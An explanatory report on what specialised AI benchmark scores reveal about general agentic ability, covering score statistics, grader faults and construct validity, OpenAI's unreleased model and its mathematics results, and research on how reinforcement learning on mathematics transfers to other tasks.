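# Specialised AI benchmarks, general agentic performance, and outside testing of unreleased models

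## What a benchmark score says, and what it leaves open

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are specialised, meaning that they test a single kind of task, such as competition mathematics, medical exam questions or repairs to computer code. By 2026 the strongest models scored near the maximum on several very hard specialised benchmarks, including in research mathematics.

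Over the same period, companies began to sell models as agents, meaning systems that carry a piece of work through from instruction to result. In agentic work, a model takes many steps with tools in an environment to reach a goal someone else set. Does a strong specialised score predict how well a model will do this work? And who can check when the model is unreleased and only its developer can run it? Both questions apply to the unreleased OpenAI model that solved open mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. In this report, "the gap" means the difference between the agentic performance expected from a model's specialised scores and its actual agentic performance.

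### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can write "I will now open the spreadsheet", but it cannot open anything without a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it through tasks.

Typically, the harness sends the model a goal, a list of tools (search the mailbox, edit a file, run a program) and the required format for requesting each one. The model writes a request. The harness carries it out in the environment, which is the mailbox, file system or website where the work happens, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop continues until the model declares the work finished or reaches its step limit. Mistakes stay in the environment. If the model enters a meeting under the wrong date at step four, the wrong date is in the calendar at step five, and the model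 may well base later steps on it.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the agent harness just described from the evaluation harness, which hands out the test tasks and records the results. People commonly call both a "harness". The guide also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the agent harness and the model together. This matters when reading a league table of models, because a better agent harness can raise the score of an unchanged model.

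### A proof and an office week

Writing a formal proof is an example of a specialised task. A mathematician states a theorem in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and asks a model for a proof that Lean accepts. A week of office administration is an example of general work. Somebody has to arrange a visit by six guests, get last month's invoices paid and keep a manager's calendar in order.

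The theorem states the goal in full, although the mathematician may have stated it wrongly. The administrator's instructions cover only a fraction of what the manager wants. For example, nobody writes down that the guests should not have to cross town between meetings, or that one small supplier needs to be paid early. A good administrator already knows these things, asks about them, or learns them after one mistake.

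A proof problem stays the same while the model works on it, and a failed attempt uses computing time. An office administrator's situation can change during a task, for example when a guest cancels or a colleague takes the meeting room. The administrator's own actions also change the situation, and some of them, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

Lean checks the proof and gives everyone the same result, but the manager, the guests and the finance department may disagree about how well the office week went. Some of them will find out only a month later that the company paid an invoice twice.

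Specialised work and agentic work overlap. A model searching for a proof may run Lean hundreds of times and read its error messages, so it is using a tool over many steps. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software, is both specialised and agentic. The office week is general because it mixes many kinds of task and leaves much of the goal unstated.

### From attempts to a score

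The evaluation harness gives the agent each task, often several times because a model's output varies between runs. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. The score is the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that passes 30 of 50 tasks, with one attempt at each, scores 60%.

A grading program might run software tests or check a database to see whether a reservation exists. It is cheap and consistent, but it can reject a valid solution that its designers did not foresee. A second language model can grade free text against a list of criteria, but its grades vary and someone has to calibrate them against human grades. Human experts are the standard for judging both methods, but they are slow and expensive.

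A benchmark's grader can fail a good solution or pass a task that was never completed. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem in the customer-service benchmark τ2-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader failed it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the opposite fault in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated health-record system. When an agent asks to change a patient's record, the benchmark returns a message that the change went through, but no record changes. The benchmark's designers chose this simplification and documented it in their paper, but the agent isn't told. The grader relies on that message as evidence, so a pass shows only that the agent filled in the request correctly.

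*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) divides "success" into whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy it worked under, and whether it was right to commit to an action at all. A grader may measure one of these well and another badly.

In the theory of educational testing, trust in the marks themselves is called the scoring inference. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) sets out this theory as the validity theorist Michael Kane developed it, and warns that if an early assumption lacks support, good evidence for the later ones does not make the argument sound.

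### Three inferences behind a headline number

Even if the grader is always right, the 60% score describes only 50 tasks, run with one harness under one set of conditions. People who quote it usually make a broader claim, which relies on up to three inferences: from the sampled tasks to all tasks of that kind, from that kind to other kinds, and from test conditions to real use.

Statistics can help with the move from sampled tasks to all tasks of the kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. For tasks that an agent passes or fails, the standard error of the score, which measures how far it would typically stray from the agent's average on the whole set, is

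SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of tasks. For 60% on 50 tasks this is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, so about 14 points: the agent's true rate could plausibly be anything from 46% to 74%. Halving that range takes four times as many tasks.

If a second model scores 70% on the same 50 tasks, and the results are treated as two separate samples, the scores differ by 10 points, give or take 19. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task, which removes some of the noise because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the margin of error shrinks to about 13 points, so the second model's lead could still be luck.

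Specialised benchmarks are often small because expert tasks are expensive to write, and on small benchmarks the formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results with known true rates. With 100 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at the extremes, giving a standard error of zero when a model passes all 50 tasks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, which in that case runs from about 93% to 100%. Standard errors can also be too small when tasks are related. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one.

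The calculations above deal with sample size. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out two further conditions for the same inference. The test data must be independent of the model, and the test cases must be drawn independently from a single population. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, violates the first condition, and adding more tasks from the same source does not fix this. Saturation is a separate problem in which the best models all score near a benchmark's maximum, leaving too little room to tell them apart.

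*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses benchmark scores to build a price index for AI services, looked for signs that models had seen the test tasks before. Six of the nine benchmarks it could test worked differently for models from different release years, as would be expected if newer models had seen the tasks. Scores on the combined scale still rose with release date and tracked two outside criteria, so a rough ranking of models can apparently hold up despite defects in the underlying scores.

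Much the same holds for inferring performance on one kind of task from another, at least where the tasks are similar. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the record of ImageNet, a prominent image-recognition benchmark. When other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same, as it did on other image collections. A model's rank may therefore generalise better than its absolute score. However, an employer who wants to know whether a model can process invoices needs the absolute score.

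Mathematics and office work differ far more than two sets of photographs do. People who are brilliant at one are usually at least competent at the other, so inferring a model's ability at one from its ability at the other feels safer than it is. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the way models depart from this human pattern. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, gives an example: a man needed to get his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and chatbots advised him to walk there. Individual lapses like this tend to disappear in later models, so the example is weak evidence about current ones. The better evidence on the gap is how closely specialised and agentic scores move together across many models. A broader set of questions may not settle whether a model is generally capable. *AI and the Everything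 in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that no fixed dataset can capture a general-purpose ability, because a benchmark gets its meaning from a specific practical task.

The remaining step is from test conditions to real use, where the length of jobs, the people who check the work and the consequences of mistakes also matter. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) traces a chain of inferences about legal research. A model scores well on a broad set of tests, so people conclude that it reasons well. They then expect a product built on it to do professional research, and lawyers to catch its mistakes. Each inference may have a sound study behind it, but the chain can still fail because what one study measured may not be what the next one starts from. Reynolds asks whether adjacent studies match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period.

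A proof benchmark and a week of office work differ in several ways. The benchmark tests a model with a proof checker, while the office uses a model with a mailbox. The tasks change from theorems to requests, and success changes from an accepted proof to a satisfied manager. By the time of the office work, the company may also be selling a later version of the model. Reynolds also gives a real example, in which vendors of legal-research tools advertised them as free of hallucination (invented or unsupported content) based on how they had built them. A later study measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

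Checking any of these inferences requires running the model again on fresh tasks, on other kinds of task, or in working conditions. Anyone who can pay for access can try this with a released model, but outsiders can test an unreleased one only if the developer gives them access.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models, because they cannot observe intelligence or conscientiousness directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Validity depends on the claim being made about the result as much as on the test itself. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its results as evidence of "logical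 reasoning".

Bean and colleagues' verdict on GSM8K is one example from a much larger review. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them by keyword and a first automatic screening, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one of the steps linking the ability of interest to the tasks, the scoring and the final claim. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so most didn't show readers a margin of error like the one calculated above.

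These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The review covers papers only up to 2024, and it may have missed benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which include some of the most quoted.

The review examined how researchers build benchmarks, while *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities and the tests measured them, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. A model that ranks high on one such test tends to rank high on the next, which helps somewhat in predicting one score from another but gives reason to doubt that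 the labels identify separate abilities the tests measure. Desai and colleagues note that a single general ability may explain the pattern, but their analysis does not isolate it. To save computing, they also left out every benchmark that takes more than one exchange with the model, so their findings cover only question-and-answer tests, not agentic work.

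## An unreleased model that solved open mathematical problems

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Four weeks later it published 722 manuscripts of further results from the model. The proofs are public, but only OpenAI can run the model, which was still unreleased when Infobae published *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) on 29 November.

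Outsiders can use the published files to check whether the proofs are right. To check whether the model found them by itself, they need OpenAI's records of how the work went. To check whether the model is generally more capable than its predecessors, they need to try it on other kinds of work.

### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, in which the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

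OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards, getting narrower and faster while the total energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions, of which A and B state that flows stay smooth and C and D state that they can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D.

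The company had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They ran it as many agents that could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem.

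One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents found a singularity there in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

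The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just begun to release, took another 17 hours to write the proof in the language of the proof checker Lean and verify it.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), out of about 300 billion for all the problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, puts the price of 300 billion tokens at $15 million at Astra's public rates. At those rates, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million, although the internal model may cost more or less to run.

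### The October manuscripts

Later in September, OpenAI said that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems but did not say which, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a public GitHub repository of the results, containing 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family can contain a main result, alternative proofs of it and further results that follow from it.

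The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal, the company expanded such evaluations because its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

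OpenAI says the average October result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. The October results are therefore a better guide than Navier–Stokes to what an ordinary user might get from the model, because few users could afford to run 10,000 agents for 88 hours.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts, still in 372 families by Techno-Science's count. About 42% of the main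 results had a Lean formalisation, and Infobae gave the same figure in late November.

### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

One family may answer several of the problems OpenAI posed, or several families may come from one problem, so dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a figure (9.3%) that may not be the share of problems the model solved. Retraction Watch treated families as problems when it described the release as progress on 372 problems.

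OpenAI also published only the manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia. If the model had solved 800 of the problems and OpenAI had published only the more significant half, the success rate would be 20%, about twice what the division gives. Any published result that turns out to be wrong or already known would lower the rate.

The 4,000 problems are also a selection, and it is unclear what larger set they represent. According to Infobae, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model poses problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the model chose some of its own problems, it may have chosen ones suited to its abilities.

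OpenAI's three-hour average is for each result, so it may leave out the computing used on problems that produced no result. If each of the 4,000 problems had used three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family.

Publishing the figure of 4,000 was still an improvement. In August, OpenAI released ten results from Astra, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that the company admitted failures on other major problems without saying how many. The article proposed choosing a set of open problems in advance and counting every failure to produce a real success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve.

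### What Lean certifies

A formal proof consists of definitions, a statement and the steps meant to prove it. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the check succeeds, the statement is proved, regardless of who or what wrote the steps. Quanta Magazine reports that this is why the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result.

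Mathematicians can also check a Lean proof without access to the model that produced it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the model Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians had confirmed the steps with several proof checkers by the next day.

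Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add new axioms, and a reader can easily check for both loopholes by searching the files. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found neither in the main files of OpenAI's August results.

It is harder to tell whether the formal statement is the one that mathematicians wanted to prove. As noze explains, a person has to read the translation, because Lean gives no error message when a mistranslation produces a different true theorem. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. Someone who forgets this can write a far easier statement than they intended, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new or important.

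Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The answer is therefore probably right, but mathematicians can't rely on the Lean check to verify the paper's steps.

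The October manuscripts are less certain as a group, because more than half of the main results have no Lean proof. Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised make up 2.4% of the original 722. That figure reflects only errors already found, and some of the texts are hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, according to Infobae.

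Some of OpenAI's later claims are harder for outsiders to check. On 26 October the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

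On 24 November, OpenAI published a preprint on how fast a computer can multiply matrices. Part of its main result has a Lean proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two computer scientists reading the preprint noticed a second, possibly major theorem that OpenAI had not announced and that no one has fully verified in Lean. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed it.

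### How much the model did by itself

A correct proof can come from a model working alone, with heavy human guidance, or from a paper it has read. OpenAI describes a good deal of human guidance in the Navier–Stokes work. People picked the problem, suggested the versions to try, moved agents towards the most promising one and had Codex combine the groups' ideas. OpenAI also says the mathematical ideas came from the agents, since the later prompts drew on their intermediate results. The solution came from a system that included the model, its harness, thousands of parallel copies and the people directing them, so someone who gives the model a single task would have only part of that system.

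The origin of the ideas is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that they had found a singularity in the Euler equations. He alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method for Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said the model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's method for the full Navier–Stokes problem was similar to the one Alpöge and Buckmaster were using.

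OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Outsiders cannot settle this without the training data. The rumour itself may also have helped OpenAI by indicating that such problems were within reach.

For most of the October results, the fixed procedure gave people less opportunity to guide the model on individual problems. It does not show that the results are new, and OpenAI has wrongly claimed new results before. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, claimed that the released model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-5 had instead found solutions in existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom,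 who maintains the database of these problems. Lean would not have caught the mistake, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

### What mathematicians asked for

In September OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI states on its website that members are not paid for the work.

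The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the October release, recommends the usual route of preprint, peer review and talks for any paper that a responsible mathematician fully understands. For results that nobody yet understands, it asks companies to publish enough for others to see how the results came about, and to help pay for efforts to understand them. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, and it promised to fund workshops and conferences. It met some, but not all, of the other requests.

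| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI provided in October |
|---|---|
| The model's name | No name |
| The prompts | No prompts |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for 10 families of results |
| Computing time and cost | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | The approximate number of problems posed |
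| A repository outside any AI company's control | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |

Readers most need the missing prompts to judge how much the model did by itself, and the missing account of failures to predict how it would do on a new problem.

AGMAI opens its recommendations by asking companies, more broadly, to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use. OpenAI did not agree. It says it is working to release the model responsibly, and that evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for scientists sooner.

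This reply gives a reason for the testing but doesn't remove the inequality that AGMAI objects to. Until the release, only OpenAI can put new questions to the model, and there are several obstacles to giving outsiders access. But the mathematical results are most of what the public knows about this model, so if OpenAI had stopped such tests as requested, outsiders would have even less evidence of what it can do.

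### The claim of general capability

OpenAI has published very little about the model outside mathematics. In its September announcement, it called the model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and reported "unprecedented performance in our benchmarks, including mathematics". In a post on the same day, OpenAI (2026) described "a step-function improvement on many benchmarks", meaning a sudden jump. This wording implies that the company also ran tests in other fields, but it named none of them and gave no scores. A chart comparing the model with Astra covers open problems, and the October release contains nothing about other kinds of work.

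The company said far more about Astra when it released that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims leading results in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work. It also claims a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. These are OpenAI's own claims, but customers with access to Astra can test them.

The Navier–Stokes project offers some evidence of agentic ability. For more than three days, thousands of agents used tools, exchanged 2.7 million messages and built on one another's results, which is much more than answering an exam question. But this was still proof work. The goal was fully stated, failed attempts did no harm and the result could be reliably checked at the end, so only one group needed to succeed.

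Understanding AI considers whether the recent mathematical results are a sign that AI is close to superintelligence, or whether the ability behind them is mostly limited to abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If it is limited in this way, models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The evidence OpenAI has published about its model fits both possibilities.

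### The Olympiad model of 2025

OpenAI had already announced in July 2025 that an unreleased experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Asher (2025), summarising what was known at the time on the Lean community's discussion forum, wrote that the model had used no tools, internet or Lean. It had roughly as much time as the students, although the amount of computing was unclear. Asher took the method to be completely general. He expected that both people learning school mathematics and researchers at the frontier of the subject would be able to use such tools to prove new statements.

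OpenAI put the solutions online, so anyone could mark them, but nobody outside the company could run the model on research problems or office work. Outsiders could test Asher's prediction only on later models that were for sale, and within mathematics it held up well. Buckmaster and Alpöge, for example, used commercial products, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in their work on the Euler equations. Their success supports the idea that progress on competition problems can carry over to research, at least with expert users. It doesn't show that the experimental model of 2025 had this ability, because OpenAI may have trained the later models differently, and it isn't evidence about work outside mathematics.

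OpenAI released Astra much sooner after announcing its mathematical results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented those results in August 2026, when the model was still internal, and customers began to get access about a month later. Astra came with claims of leading results in many fields besides mathematics, which is modest evidence that the newer model is general too. If OpenAI releases the newer model, outsiders will be able to test it in the same way. But they may not be testing the version that did the mathematics, because OpenAI was still training the model when it announced the Navier–Stokes proof.

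## Why skill at checkable problems may not carry over

Companies can train a model on mathematics cheaply and extensively because a program can mark the answers. The model may pick up habits that help with any task, such as checking its own work, or methods that help only with mathematics. After training, a marking program also lets a user run many attempts and keep one that passes. Both advantages shrink or disappear in work that no program can mark.

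### Training with automatic checks

A language model first learns to predict the next word fragment in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it then improves by trial and error. One round of training on mathematics has five steps:

1. A training program gives the model a problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes several different attempts.
3. A checker compares the final answer of each attempt with the known one.
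4. Each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
5. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

A common method for the last step, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

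If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

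In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 such updates, each based on 512 problems with 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.6 million attempts in all. Human experts could never mark that many. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test of AI-written proofs that needed 30 expert referees for 39 submissions.

### Tasks with and without a usable check

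Even within mathematics, some problems are easier to mark than others. *GlyphBench* (2026) used only problems with a single numerical answer for mathematics training, leaving out proofs, ambiguous questions and multi-part questions. For code, it rewarded the model only if the program passed every test supplied with the task. The proof checker Lean can mark proofs automatically, provided that someone has stated the theorem correctly.

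Metz reports that reinforcement learning works less well in creative writing, philosophy and some of the sciences because good and bad answers are harder to define in these fields. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) outlines the usual approach to open-ended requests, in which a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as rewards. A confident but wrong answer can then earn a high reward if people tend to like such answers.

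A week of office administration is even harder to use for training. Sixteen attempts at the same week would need sixteen copies of the office, with the same guests and colleagues, and each attempt would take a week. When a mistake was discovered late, like the invoice paid twice, the trainer would have to work out which of several hundred steps caused it. A simulated office is faster and easy to reset, but it can reward only what its designers thought to check.

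### What a verifier adds after training

A verifier is a check, available while the work is going on, that tells a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance per attempt. With p = 0.02 and k = 200, this is 1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98.

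A user with a verifier therefore gets a right answer 98% of the time. Without one, the user has 200 answers, doesn't know which four or so are right, and has a 2% chance of picking a right one at random. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answers agree with one another more often than the wrong ones do.

Many office tasks don't allow repeated attempts. For example, an agent can't send guests 200 different invitations and keep the best one. The relevant measure for such tasks is the chance that the first attempt succeeds or, for a task that comes up every day, that every attempt succeeds (pass^k).

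Even where a verifier exists, the formula can mislead when applied to a benchmark score. It assumes that the model solves a given problem on 2% of its attempts, but a model could also score 2% by solving 2% of the problems every time and the rest never. In that case, 200 attempts at each problem would still produce a score of 2%.

### The FrontierMath Erdős results

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of this kind that uses real research problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked Thomas Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. The benchmark states 68 conjectures in Lean, and a model must prove or disprove each one. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

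Epoch tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra's prices were not yet public, so Epoch's software counted its attempts against the budget at an older model's prices, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch excluded a third solution because it had cost $405.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a total computing cost of over $220,000. That is about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the official run.

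Astra's successes were concentrated in a few problems. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but it failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other problems, each of which it tried two to five times. About 7% of attempts succeeded on problems it tried more than once. If every attempt had had that same chance, Astra would have solved about a dozen different problems instead of five. On most of the unsolved problems, its chance may have been zero or too small to show up in three attempts. If the chance on one of them were 2%, the 200 attempts in the earlier calculation would cost $60,000 at $300 each.

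These results are already out of date as a guide to what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from the manuscripts that OpenAI published that month. That count is not a score for OpenAI's unreleased model, because Epoch did not run the model under the fixed budget.

Formalising a proof so that a verifier can check it can also take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model solved the Erdős unit distance problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but a later translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still fail the benchmark because it ran out of money while formalising it. On the other hand, the benchmark supplies a finished question, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is the harder part of much research. They cite the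 mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover a crucial intermediate result than to prove it.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

The most direct way to see whether mathematical skill carries over is to train a model on mathematics alone and test it on other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* after examining more than 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Other developers had already trained these models to reason, and all the models did well on mathematics.

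Huan and colleagues used three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science questions and programming) and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions). For each group they calculated the average relative gain over the model's earlier version:

gain = average of (new score − old score) / old score

The transferability index is the relative gain in one of the other groups divided by the relative gain in mathematics, times 100. An index of 50 means the other group improved half as much as mathematics, and a negative index means it got worse.

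Some developers had trained their models with reinforcement learning, and others had used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. All nine supervised models with listed results got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models improved.

The models' different starting points weaken this comparison. Seven of the nine supervised models started from versions that could already follow instructions well, so they had a lot of ability to lose. All six reinforcement-learning models started from raw versions, which had more room to improve.

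Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of one raw model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. The other learned to reproduce solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after the researchers had discarded those with wrong answers. The scores below are percentages.

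| Group | Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
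| Other reasoning | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Other reasoning | HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Little reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Little reasoning | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Little reasoning | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Little reasoning | HaluEval (recognising false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

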